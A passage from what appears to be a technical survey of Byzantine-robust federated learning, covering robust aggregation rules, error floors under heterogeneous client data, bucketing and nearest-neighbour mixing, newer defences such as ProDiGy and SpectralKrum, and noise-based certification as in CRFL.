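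Suppose a parameter has risen by 1 per round for a long time and now stands at 10. With α = 0.8, s₁ is 9.75 and s₂ is 9.5, so the prediction is 10 + 4 × 0.25 = 11, which continues the trend exactly. The server then measures each client's distance from the prediction, splits the clients into two groups by distance, and drops the farther group.

Robust-FL can work even when most of the current round's clients are harmful, because its prediction doesn't come from them. With 30 clients training on digits, it kept accuracy at about 98% with up to 60% of them using wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, when 30% or 40% of clients made small, steady pushes, most of the other defences scored 10–15% lower than Robust-FL.

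The method depends on a good initial model and a well-chosen α. Li and colleagues first train the model on 10 to 20 clean examples, because predictions from a random start could drift towards the harmful clients. When half the clients used wrong labels, accuracy after 30 rounds was below 45% for α under 0.3, 96% at 0.8 and 83% at 0.9. An operator would have to choose α without knowing which attack to expect.

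Robust-FL also drops one group in every round, even when all clients are honest, and the dropped clients are likely to be those with unusual data. Because Robust-FL doesn't track individual clients, the theorem about rules that ignore identity still applies. A malicious change small enough to pass the filter becomes part of the global model, and the next prediction continues in the same direction.

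## What robust aggregation costs when clients' data differ

A robust rule can make a model worse even when nobody attacks it. Suppose nine honest clients train a model with one parameter. Six send an update of 0 and three send an update of 3. The mean is 1, but the median is 0, so aggregating with the median leaves the model unchanged. The geometric median and Krum also return 0, while a trimmed mean returns 0.6 with f = 2 and 0 with f = 3.

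When clients' updates differ because their data differ, the difference recurs in every round. Suppose a parameter value of 0 best fits the data of six clients, 3 best fits the data of the other three, and each client's loss is half the squared distance from its best value. Starting from 0, plain averaging moves the model towards 1, where the average loss is 1. The median keeps it at 0, where the average loss is 1.5. Compared with the loss at 1, each majority client's loss falls from 0.5 to 0, but each minority client's loss rises from 2 to 4.5.

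Another robust rule wouldn't solve this. As in the earlier example of 16 zeros and four ones, any rule with a finite robustness coefficient κ for f = 3 must return exactly 0, because the three clients sending 3 might be harmful. The squared error is 1 and the variance of all nine updates is 2, so the ratio of squared error to variance is one half.

When an operator overestimates f and no client is harmful, the earlier lower bound on κ becomes f/(n − f). For nine clients, this is 1/8 when f is 1, 1/2 when f is 3 and 4/5 when f is 4. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that the effect extends to training, where a rule that withstands more harmful clients worsens the convergence that gradient descent can guarantee without attackers.

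### Clients with rare data

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured how much robust aggregation lowers accuracy when clients' data differ. They used 20 honest clients and no attackers, and trained on handwritten digits with each class made rarer than the one before. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
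|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 |

When clients' data differed, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned to recognise only the two or three most common digits, while centred clipping matched the plain mean. The accuracy figures understate this damage because the test images must have been as unbalanced as the training images. If all ten digits had been equally common, a model that recognised only three could have scored at most 30%. An operator who worries about rare data should therefore measure accuracy for each class or group of clients, as well as overall.

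Larger batches don't help here. They reduce the differences between honest clients' gradients that come from random sampling, but a client that holds only 7s will send a gradient for 7s whatever its batch size.

Defences that exclude whole clients can have the same problem. In experiments without attackers, *FedRAD* (2021) found that two such defences, AFA and FedMGDA+, blocked some healthy clients and slowed training when clients' data were very different. Plain federated averaging still performed well.

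An attacker can make the imbalance worse without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in the same paper, all harmful clients copy one honest client, so its data count several times. When five of the 25 clients were copying and clients' data differed, accuracy was 64% with the median, 37% with Krum and 93% with the plain mean.

### The part of the error that more training doesn't remove

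In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proved how close robust training can get to a solution. They consider gradient descent in which the server replaces the mean with a rule that has robustness coefficient κ. After T rounds, the squared length of the honest gradient is at most

4κG² + 4L × (initial gap) / T

The honest gradient is the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, and it is zero at a solution. G² is an upper limit on the variance among the honest clients' gradients for all values of the model's parameters. L limits how fast the honest gradient changes as the parameters change, and the initial gap is the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The theorem assumes that clients compute gradients on all their data, that the learning rate is 1/L, and that the server keeps the model from the round whose aggregated gradient has the smallest norm.

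With κ = 0.5, G² = 0.2, L = 2 and an initial gap of 5, the limit after T rounds is 0.4 + 40/T. It is 0.8 after 100 rounds, 0.44 after 1,000 and 0.404 after 10,000. More training shrinks 40/T towards zero but does not reduce the 0.4. If all honest clients have the same data, G² is zero and the constant term is zero too, even with harmful clients present.

A single round shows where the floor comes from. The loss falls by at least

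(squared honest gradient − squared aggregation error) / 2L

and the squared aggregation error is at most κG². While the squared honest gradient is larger than κG², every round makes progress. Once it is smaller, the aggregation error can cancel the progress or reverse it. (The factor of 4 in the theorem comes from having to choose one model at the end. If one averages the squared gradient over all rounds instead, the same reasoning gives κG² + 2L × (initial gap) / T.)

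Faster optimisation methods affect only the part of the error that shrinks with training. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) used acceleration and variance reduction to design methods that approach the floor about as fast as possible, but they also proved that the floor remains. For neural networks and other non-convex models trained with noisy gradients, halving the remaining distance to the floor, measured as gradient length, can take 16 times as many gradient computations.

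### Two situations that look the same to the server

Every training method has some error floor because the server can't distinguish a harmful client from an honest one with unusual data. The example of 16 zeros and four ones, with up to four harmful clients, also shows this limit. Each 0 or 1 is now the parameter value that best fits one client's data, and the loss function is the same as before.

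The best model for the honest clients is 0 if the four unusual clients are harmful, and 0.25 if they are honest and four of the others are harmful. The server receives the same messages in every round in both cases, so the best compromise is 0.125, which is off by 0.125 in each. The honest clients' squared gradient is then 0.0156, which is one twelfth of the variance among honest clients in the second case (0.1875).

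Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a general theorem. For any algorithm, there are honest clients and harmful ones for which the squared honest gradient stays at or above a constant times

(f/n) × G²

The limit doesn't depend on how many rounds the server runs or how many gradients the clients compute. A rule whose κ is proportional to f/n, such as the trimmed mean when few clients are harmful, therefore has the best possible floor up to a constant factor. In the example, a rule with the lowest possible κ, 1/3, would have to return 0 and could leave a squared gradient of 0.0625, four times the minimum.

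A server with reliable data of its own could check which clients' updates improve the model, so the argument would not apply to it. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) leaves such methods out of its analysis because clean data are often unavailable to the server.

### Heterogeneity that grows away from the solution

The theorem requires a single G² that holds for every possible model, and even simple problems may not have one. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example from least-squares regression with one parameter θ and two honest clients. One client has a data point with input 1 and target 0, so its gradient is θ. The other has input 0 and target 1, so its prediction and gradient are always 0. The mean gradient is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4. The variance is 1 at θ = 2 and 10,000 at θ = 200, so no fixed G² is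 large enough.

The variance in this example always equals the squared mean gradient, which suggests a more flexible condition. Honest clients satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if

honest variance ≤ G² + B² × squared honest gradient

for every model. G² measures the disagreement that remains at a solution, where the honest gradient is zero. B² measures how much more clients may disagree as the model moves away from it, which happens when the loss rises steeply for some clients and gently for others. The two regression clients satisfy the condition with G² = 0 and B² = 1.

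If G² is zero, all honest clients' gradients are zero at the same model, and training can in principle reach that model despite harmful clients. Karimireddy and colleagues proved this for small B², and argued that G² is typically zero for models with enough parameters to fit every client's data. It is not zero when clients need different answers to the same input, such as when a model predicts the next word for people who would continue the same phrase differently.

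### A lower breakdown point

With uniformly bounded heterogeneity, robust training can tolerate any share of harmful clients below one half. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues proved that a larger B² lowers this breakdown point. No algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

and below that limit, the honest clients' loss can still exceed its minimum by at least

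(1/8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

where μ measures how sharply the honest clients' average loss curves around its minimum. The theorem requires this average loss to be smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped), with G² above zero.

The table shows the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for 20 clients.

| B² | Breakdown point | f = 2 | f = 4 | f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
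| 2 | 25% | 0.17 | 1.00 | no bound |
| 3 | 20% | 0.20 | no bound | no bound |

With four harmful clients (f = 4), raising B² from 0 to 2 triples the minimum error. At B² = 2, a fifth harmful client removes the bound on the error, because 20 − 4 × 5 is zero. With two harmful clients, the same rise in B² increases the minimum error by a third.

A simplified version of the proof's construction shows why 25% can be too many. Suppose a parameter affects the predictions for one rare word. Ten of the 20 clients never use the word, so they always send 0 for it. Five clients have data that fit a parameter value of 0, and the other five have data that fit a value of z. One of these two groups is harmful, but the server can't know which, so the best it can do is choose the value halfway between 0 and z. The error is then half of z, and the attacker can make z as large as it likes. The harmful clients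 are only a quarter of the total, but they are half of those whose data contain information about the parameter.

In the example, five of the 15 honest clients send a gradient g and ten send 0. Their mean is g/3 and their variance is 2g²/9, which is twice the squared mean, so B² is 2. In general, if f honest clients have relevant data and the other n − 2f honest clients don't, then B² = (n − 2f)/f, which rearranges to the formula f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

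### What existing rules can guarantee

For robust gradient descent with learning rate 1/L, *Robust Distributed Learning* also gives an upper limit. The average squared honest gradient over T rounds is at most

[κG² + 2L × (initial gap) / T] / (1 − κB²)

provided that κB² is below 1. With the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), this matches the lower limit up to a constant and gives the same breakdown point.

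The κ values proven for actual rules are higher than the best possible value. For 20 clients with f = 4, the trimmed mean has a κ of 2.67, so its guarantee covers only B² below 0.38, compared with B² below 3 for the best possible rule. With f = 1, the trimmed mean's κ is 0.35 and its guarantee extends to a B² of about 2.8. These limits on B² may be too low, because the κ values are upper bounds.

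Dividing by 1 − κB² raises the floor and slows training. If κB² is 0.5, the guarantee requires twice as many rounds for the same reduction in the shrinking part of the error, and if it is 0.9, ten times as many. Allouah and colleagues also saw slower training in their experiments, but when they wrote, it was an open question whether every robust method must slow training in this way.

Ruan and colleagues have since shown that the raised floor, κG²/(1 − κB²), is the best general guarantee possible based on κ alone. For any κ, they construct a rule and a training problem on which gradient descent, with or without momentum, ends up with an error of at least a constant times this floor. A rule may do better if it has structure that κ doesn't measure. When gradients are noisy and clients don't use momentum, the floor also includes the term κσ²/(1 − κB²), where σ² is the variance of the noise.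 Client momentum removes this noise term but not the term caused by heterogeneity.

### How the theory compares with experiments

Allouah and colleagues tested the breakdown point on handwritten digits. Each of ten honest clients held images of only one digit, and between one and nine harmful clients sent reversed gradients. The server mixed similar gradients and then applied the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed once more than about a quarter of the clients were harmful, well below one half.

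A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to a B² of 2. The experiment supports the claim that heterogeneity lowers the breakdown point but is weak evidence for the exact formula. With ten honest clients, adding a fourth harmful client raises the harmful share from 23% to 29%, so the test could not locate the limit precisely. The rules also have a higher κ than the theoretical minimum, which could make them fail earlier.

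A second experiment used least-squares regression, where a uniform G² may not exist. Seven honest clients held one data point each, and three harmful clients tried four attacks. Training still converged, which the older theory couldn't explain. With 20 honest clients, the new upper limit followed the shape of the measured error as the number of harmful clients grew. But when more than a quarter of the clients were harmful, the limit exceeded the loss of the untrained model and so gave no useful information.

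### When larger batches reduce B²

The general theory takes G² and B² as given, and the available upper bound on B² can be very pessimistic. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² is at most 2Lₘₐₓ/μ − 1, where Lₘₐₓ is the largest L of any honest client's loss. If Lₘₐₓ is ten times μ, this gives a B² of 19 and a breakdown point below 5%. For the two regression clients, the bound gives a B² of 3, although 1 is enough.

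Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, instead calculate heterogeneity from a model of the data. In their linear version, each honest client has its own true coefficients, and its targets are those coefficients times the inputs, plus noise. In every round each client draws τ new examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the honest variance, averaged over rounds, is at most

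differences between true coefficients + (squared honest gradient) / τ + (label noise) / τ

so 1/τ plays the part of B², and the differences between clients' true coefficients stay in G².

B² falls as batches grow because averaging over more examples reduces chance differences between clients' gradients. In a simple example, all clients have the same true coefficient, labels have no noise, and each input is 0 or √2 with equal probability. A client's gradient is then proportional to the average squared input in its batch, which has mean 1 and variance 1/τ for a batch of τ examples. The variance among honest clients' gradients is therefore about 1/τ times the square of their mean gradient, so B² is about 1 for single examples and 0.01 for batches of 100.

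Once batches are large enough, training converges for any fixed κ, even when κB² is 1 or more. This still requires that fewer than half of the clients be harmful. The floor includes κ times the differences between the clients' true coefficients, and more data doesn't remove this term. The minimum batch size grows with κ, but its formula contains unspecified constants, so an operator can't use it directly to choose a batch size.

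The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Clients draw new examples in every round instead of reusing a fixed dataset.
- Every honest client's inputs are bounded and have the same scale in all directions, with no correlation between features.
- Label noise averages zero and rarely takes extreme values.
- All clients take part in every round and send a single gradient, without further local training.
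- The same clients stay harmful throughout.

Toso and colleagues extend the analysis to nonlinear regression. For this case, they also require honest clients' inputs to come from the same distribution and add conditions on the model and its loss.

The assumption about inputs matters most, because it removes the cause of the lower breakdown point. In the rare-word example, ten clients never encounter the relevant input, and larger batches wouldn't change that, because they only reduce disagreement due to chance. Clients also can't always meet the assumption by rescaling their inputs. If two clients share a true slope of 1 but one has inputs twice as large, rescaling them to match makes one slope twice the other. This moves the difference from B² to G².

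### Estimating G and B in a trial run

An operator can estimate both quantities with trusted or simulated clients. Allouah and colleagues first train a model without harmful clients, then choose a starting point far away and compute all honest gradients at 101 evenly spaced points on the line between the two. At each point they record the honest variance and the squared honest gradient. For each candidate B², the matching G² is the largest value of

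honest variance − B² × squared honest gradient

and they pick the pair that gives the smallest error bound. Saved models from the trial run are a sensible alternative to points on a line, since training may never pass near an arbitrary distant point.

Here is an invented example with three saved models:

| Stage | Squared honest gradient | Honest variance | Remainder if B² = 1 | Remainder if B² = 2 |
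|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16 | 18 | 2 | −14 |
| Middle | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Late | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

G² has to be 18 when B² = 0, 2 when B² = 1, and 1.5 when B² = 2. Multiplying these G² values by the factors in the earlier table for n = 20 and f = 4 gives 6, 1 and 1.5, so B² = 1 is the best of these three choices. A uniform bound (B² = 0) would have overstated the minimum error sixfold.

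The operator can estimate κ in the same trial by simulating attacks, dividing the squared aggregation error by the honest variance in each round, and taking the largest ratio. If κ is estimated at 0.4, the predicted floor is 0.4 × 2 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.3, and training may need up to 1.7 times as many rounds.

These estimates can be too low because they cover only the models and attacks in the trial, and a real attacker may steer training to models outside it. Small batches make the estimates too high, because gradient noise adds to the measured variance. To correct for this, each client can compute two gradients at the same model from separate batches. Half the average squared difference between them estimates the noise, which the operator can subtract from the honest variance.

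### Telling slow training from a floor

The length of the server's aggregate does not reliably show whether training has finished. In the opening example, the median is 0 at a model where the honest gradient still has length 1. The operator should instead measure the squared length of the gradient of the trusted clients' average loss at several points in a long trial run.

If the error follows the theorem's pattern, a floor plus a term proportional to 1/T, the operator can estimate the floor by doubling the error after 2T rounds and subtracting the error after T rounds. If the error is 0.8 after 100 rounds and 0.6 after 200, the estimate is 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the error after 200 rounds were 0.4 instead, the estimate would be zero, and the remaining error would be due only to slow training. Real curves are noisy and may not follow this pattern exactly, so the operator should average over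 neighbouring rounds and check that later pairs give a similar estimate.

If there is a floor, a few changes to the trial can identify its cause. It makes sense to try them in this order:

| Change | Likely cause if the floor drops |
|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate and train for longer | Ordinary gradient noise, which also affects plain averaging |
| Add client momentum or use larger batches | Gradient noise that the robust rule turns into a lasting error |
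| Replace the robust rule with the plain mean | Heterogeneity, which the robust rule turns into a lasting error |

Ruan and colleagues separated the effects of noise and heterogeneity by training 17 clients on handwritten digits with no attackers. When clients had similar data but used one image per gradient, robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, and momentum closed most of the gap. When clients had very different data (an alpha of 0.1) and used 64 images per gradient, momentum did almost nothing to close the gap. An operator who sees the second pattern needs to lower κ, either by using a smaller f, if there are good grounds for one, or by mixing similar updates before aggregation.

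## Mixing updates before aggregation when data differ

Before applying a robust rule, a server can average clients' updates with one another to make the honest ones more alike. This step, called pre-aggregation, reduces the differences that come from the clients' data, which client momentum does not remove. Bucketing averages updates in random groups, while nearest-neighbour mixing averages each update with the ones most similar to it.

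### Averaging in random groups

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing in the paper where they measured how badly robust rules handle rare data. In each round the server shuffles the updates, splits them into groups of s, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages.

Averaging s randomly chosen updates divides their variance by about s. In an earlier example, ten honest clients sent −1, ten sent +1 and one harmful client sent +1. The honest mean is 0, but the median of all 21 updates is +1. If the server averages random pairs, about half of the pairs contain one −1 and one +1 and average to 0. The median of the resulting values (ten pair averages and one leftover update) is 0 in all but about one shuffle in 1,400.

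As with group averages under secure aggregation, the drawback is that one harmful client corrupts its whole group's average. Suppose five of 20 clients are harmful and the server forms ten pairs. In 52% of shuffles, the five land in different pairs and control half of the averages, so no aggregation rule can bound the error. Groups of two therefore lower the breakdown point from one half to one quarter. In general, with f harmful clients among n, the group size s must be smaller than n/(2f). With five harmful clients among 100, groups can have at most nine members.

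Wang and colleagues saw this limit in tests on handwritten digits with 20 clients. Under an enlarged inner-product attack, the rules withstood at least six harmful clients without bucketing, but with bucketing they failed once there were more than four.

### The mimic attack

The harmful client in the first example sends exactly what ten honest clients send. This is a small case of the mimic attack, which, together with the failures on unbalanced data, motivated bucketing. If five harmful clients copy one of 20 honest clients, that client's data get 24% of the weight in a plain average instead of 5%. A robust rule can make the imbalance worse by treating the copies as the centre of the honest group.

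The attack depends on clients having different data. When clients had similar data, every rule that Karimireddy and colleagues tested kept at least 90% accuracy under attack. The table shows accuracy in per cent for clients with different data. The runs without an attack used 20 clients and unbalanced digits, while the mimic runs used 25 clients, five of them harmful, and balanced digits.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, pairs | Mimic | Mimic, pairs |
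|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

Under the mimic attack, mixing updates in pairs brought the geometric median's performance close to the plain mean's, but Krum remained far behind. The plain mean did well only because copies of an honest update can't move it far.

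Larger groups sped up convergence in a test with 53 clients, but pairs were good enough and still worked when nearly a quarter of the clients were harmful. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend using pairs together with client momentum. Momentum alone was not enough against inner-product manipulation or small, steady pushes when clients' data differed.

How well bucketing works also depends on the shuffle. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues point out that it reduces the variance only on average over all possible shuffles. If a shuffle groups similar clients together, the group averages differ as much as the original updates did, and harmful clients can do the most damage in those rounds.

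### Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours

Allouah and colleagues therefore proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the mean of the n − f updates closest to it, including the update itself, and then applies a robust rule to the n mixed updates.

Suppose five clients train a model with one parameter and f is 1. The honest clients send 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 1.5, and the harmful client sends 10. The median is 2. With mixing, each update is averaged with its three nearest neighbours:

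| Update | Values averaged | Mixed update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 (harmful) | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 4 |

The median of the mixed updates is 1.5, exactly the honest mean.

In the example with 21 clients, mixing turns each −1 into 0 and each +1 into 0.1. The median becomes 0.1, so its squared error falls from 1 to 0.01. Bucketing usually gives exactly 0 here, but mixing gives the same small error every time.

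Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has robustness coefficient κ, then with mixing in front its coefficient is at most

8f / (n − f) × (κ + 1)

The proof compares an honest update's n − f nearest neighbours with the n − f honest updates. The two sets differ in at most f members. Any harmful update in the neighbourhood is at least as close as the honest one it displaced, which limits how far it can pull the average. The average squared distance between the mixed honest updates and the original honest mean is therefore at most 8f/(n − f) times the honest variance. The factor κ + 1 accounts for the error that the robust rule adds and the shift in the honest updates' mean that mixing causes.

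With 100 clients, two of them harmful, mixing lowers the median's proven κ from 4.17 to 0.84, and the guaranteed error floor falls in the same proportion. The new κ shrinks roughly in proportion to the harmful share, f/n, which is the best possible order. Without mixing, κ for the median, the geometric median and Krum never falls below 1/3.

The method's computation grows in proportion to dn², as Krum's does, so it suits dozens of clients better than thousands. Allouah and colleagues suggest approximate neighbour searches to speed it up.

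The experiment tested mixing on digits, with 17 clients whose data differed greatly (an alpha of 0.1). Four clients were harmful, and all 17 used momentum. The table shows each rule's lowest score across five attacks, where a score is the highest accuracy, in per cent, at any point in a run. Training without harmful clients reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
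|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

(The median and the trimmed mean tie under bucketing because they become the same rule. Pairing 17 clients gives nine averages, and dropping four at each end leaves only the middle one.)

On CIFAR-10 with two harmful clients among 17, the advantage of nearest-neighbour mixing over bucketing depended on the attack. When the harmful clients made small, steady pushes and alpha was 1, both medians with bucketing ended near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while nearest-neighbour mixing did much better. When they used wrong labels, both methods reached good accuracy, though bucketing was slower.

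### When mixing makes the result worse

If the harmful client in the five-client example sends 3.5 instead of 10, mixing increases the error from 0.5 to 0.875. The averages that replace 0 and 1 still exclude the harmful value and equal 1.5. But 0 is the farthest value from 2, 3 and 3.5, so the averages that replace those three exclude the honest 0 and equal 2.375. As a result, the median is 2.375 with mixing and 2 without it.

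Mixing reduces the variance of the honest updates from 1.25 to 0.19 in this case, but it also moves their mean from 1.5 to 1.94, and the median lands on the wrong side of the shifted mean. The theorem limits the largest possible error relative to the honest variance, so it doesn't guarantee a smaller error for every set of updates. Mixing also made the result worse in the digit experiment, where the geometric median reached 92.0% against small, steady pushes without mixing and 81.3% with it.

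The theorem doesn't even improve the worst-case guarantee in every setting. The new limit is lower than the original κ only if

f/n < κ / (8 + 9κ)

Wang and colleagues reported this condition in July 2026 and credited it to the textbook *Robust Machine Learning* (2024). It is a rearrangement of the theorem. The right-hand side stays below 1/9 however large κ is, so the theorem can't show an improvement once about 11% of clients are harmful. With the κ values proven for each rule, the limit is about 9.4% for the two medians and 9.8% for Krum.

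The trimmed mean never meets the condition, because its proven κ is already of order f/n. With two harmful clients among 100, its limit would rise from 0.13 to 0.18. Yet in the digit experiment, where 24% of clients were harmful, the trimmed mean gained more than 50 percentage points from mixing. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain such gains better than a worst-case one.

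Even when the condition holds, mixing can make individual rounds worse. Suppose 17 honest clients send 0, two send +1 and one sends −2, so the honest mean is 0. A single harmful client, only 4.8% of the total, sends +1. Without mixing, the median is 0, which matches the honest mean. With mixing, the clients at 0 drop the honest −2 because it is the farthest value, and the median becomes 0.15.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mixing worked far beyond the proven range. With half of the digit data sorted by label, several rules with mixing stayed accurate even when nine of 20 clients were harmful. With six harmful clients, mixing helped as long as at most 60% of the data were sorted, but the rules failed above 80%. As honest updates grow farther apart, harmful ones are more likely to be among their nearest neighbours.

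### Newer rules for clients with different data

Three methods from 2025 try to separate harmful updates from unusual honest ones by using other information as well as distance.

*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) uses the fact that colluding clients often send suspiciously similar updates. Its rule, ProDiGy, gives each update two scores. The proximity score is high when an update is close to others, but it ignores the f − 1 nearest and the f farthest so that colluding clients can't raise one another's scores. The dissimilarity score is the standard deviation of the update and its f − 1 nearest neighbours, divided by the length of their mean. The server multiplies the two scores, drops the f updates with the lowest products and averages the rest, using the products as weights. ProDiGy requires the same order of computation as nearest-neighbour mixing.

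If f harmful clients send identical updates, the standard deviation of those updates is zero, so ProDiGy gives them scores of zero and the server drops them all. In a CIFAR-10 test with ten clients, three of them harmful, an alpha of 0.1 and ten local steps per round, ProDiGy's worst accuracy under five attacks was 61%. Five other rules, all used with nearest-neighbour mixing, had worst accuracies of 10–24%. They did worst against an attack in which all harmful clients send the same vector to push the model slightly but steadily.

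ProDiGy was weaker when each harmful client reversed its own gradient, because the reversed gradients differ from one another. On a handwriting dataset with 100 clients, 30 of them harmful, ProDiGy reached 79% accuracy under this attack, compared with 81–83% for the other rules with mixing and 87% for the plain mean. ProDiGy has no proven guarantee and works best with an accurate estimate of f, the number of harmful clients.

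Ergisi and colleagues didn't test the mimic attack, in which harmful clients copy an honest one. If f harmful clients do this, all f + 1 identical updates get a dissimilarity score of zero, so the server drops the honest client along with the copies. An attacker could use this to exclude a client with rare data.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), the server learns how much weight to give each client instead of scoring updates by a fixed formula. The weights add up to one, none may exceed a cap, and only a set number may be above zero. With ten clients, eight non-zero weights and a cap of 1/8, the server can only choose which two clients to exclude, and the other eight get equal weight. A cap of 1/5 lets it weight the eight unequally.

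Each step takes two exchanges with the clients. The server collects gradients and computes a provisional model using the old client weights. The clients then report their loss and gradient on that model. The server raises a client's weight if its original gradient aligns with the new weighted average, and lowers each client's weight in proportion to its reported loss. It then enforces the limits on the weights.

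Parsa and colleagues report better accuracy than existing defences on two datasets under five attacks, especially when clients' data differ greatly and many clients are malicious. They designed the method for organisations that take part in every round, and argue that faster learning offsets much of the extra communication. But weighting clients by their losses could give unusual clients too little influence. A hospital with difficult cases would honestly report a high loss and so receive less weight, even though the model needs to learn more from its data.

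*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, compares updates with the model's recent history. It relies on the observation that the combined updates of successive rounds vary mostly along a few directions. The server stores about 50 past aggregates and uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary. It then applies Krum's scores to the new updates' positions along those directions and selects n − f − 2 updates. From these, it discards any with an unusually large component outside those directions and averages the rest.

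On CIFAR-10 with an alpha of 0.1, plain Krum averaged 26–28% accuracy across the attacks. Tripathi and colleagues found SpectralKrum competitive with eight other defences against reversed gradients and against attacks designed to exploit the stored history. It had no consistent advantage when harmful clients used wrong labels or shifted their updates within the range of honest ones, because such updates lie along the same directions as honest updates. The length limit may also be too strict for unusual honest clients, because the server sets it from past aggregates, which are averages and so tend to vary less than a single client's update.

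### Choosing a method

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Clients hold similar data | A robust rule without mixing |
| Data differ, there are at most a few dozen clients, and the server sees each update | Nearest-neighbour mixing, then the trimmed mean |
| Data differ, and there are thousands of clients per round or the server sees only group sums | Bucketing in pairs, then the geometric median, if well under a quarter of clients may be harmful |
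| Data differ greatly, and 30% or more of clients may be harmful | A trial of nearest-neighbour mixing, ProDiGy and the truncated-quadratic rule |

Centred clipping without mixing is another option if the operator can find a suitable clipping radius. Karimireddy and colleagues prefer it to bucketing with the geometric median, which they suggest when the radius is hard to set. Learnable weights are harder to justify because they double the exchanges per step, as is SpectralKrum because it helps only against some attacks.

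Before adopting any of these methods, the operator should test it on trusted clients with simulated attacks, including the mimic attack and small, steady pushes. The operator can estimate κ from these tests as described earlier, with and without mixing, using the variance of the honest updates before mixing in both cases. The method with the lowest estimate is the safest choice, even if another has a smaller average error.

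The trial should also cover several values of f, because a high value removes much of the benefit for honest minorities. In the earlier example with nine honest clients, six sent 0 and three sent 3, so the mean was 1 and the median 0. Nearest-neighbour mixing raises the median to 0.75 when f is 1 and to 0.43 when f is 2. When f is 3, the six clients that sent 0 average only with one another, so the median returns to 0.

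## Adding noise and certifying the result

Clipping, robust centres and mixing limit how far harmful clients can move the model, but don't stop them completely. Random noise can mask the remaining effect. If the noise is large enough relative to that effect, the trained model behaves almost as it would have without it, and the server can sometimes produce a certificate, which is a proof that a particular prediction would have been the same.

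### How noise hides a small push

Suppose 100 clients take part in a round and the server clips every update to length 1, so a single client can move the average by at most 0.01. The server then adds independent random noise to each parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The client's shift is at most a tenth as large as the typical noise in the same direction. Whatever the client sends, it can raise the probability of any outcome, such as the model labelling a certain car as a bird, by at most 4 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 0.01 instead, the limit would be 38 points.

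Clipping has to come first, because a client that can send an update of any length can always outweigh the noise.

Only noise along the direction of the attacker's push helps to hide it, but the server doesn't know that direction, so it has to add noise in every direction. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters has a length of about σ√d. With σ = 0.001, the length is about 1 for a model with a million parameters and about 10 for one with 100 million.

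The table shows the noise needed to hold one harmful client to the 4-point limit in a model with a million parameters. The honest average is never longer than 1.

| Clients per round | Largest push by one client | Noise per parameter | Total length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The damage is somewhat smaller than the total length of the noise suggests, because much of the noise cancels out in any one prediction and later training corrects some of it. Even so, hiding a client's contribution reduces accuracy far less in a large population of phones than in a small group of organisations.

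Noise also masks a repeated push less well than a single one. Over 100 rounds, pushes in the same direction add up to 100 times the original, while independent noise grows only tenfold, so the 4-point limit rises to 38 points.

### CRFL step by step

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, were the first to certify federated models against backdoors. The name stands for certifiably robust federated learning. In each round, the server:

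1. averages the clients' updates and applies the result to the model as usual;
2. clips the model itself, shortening its whole parameter vector to a threshold ρ (rho) if it is longer;
3. adds normally distributed noise to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients.

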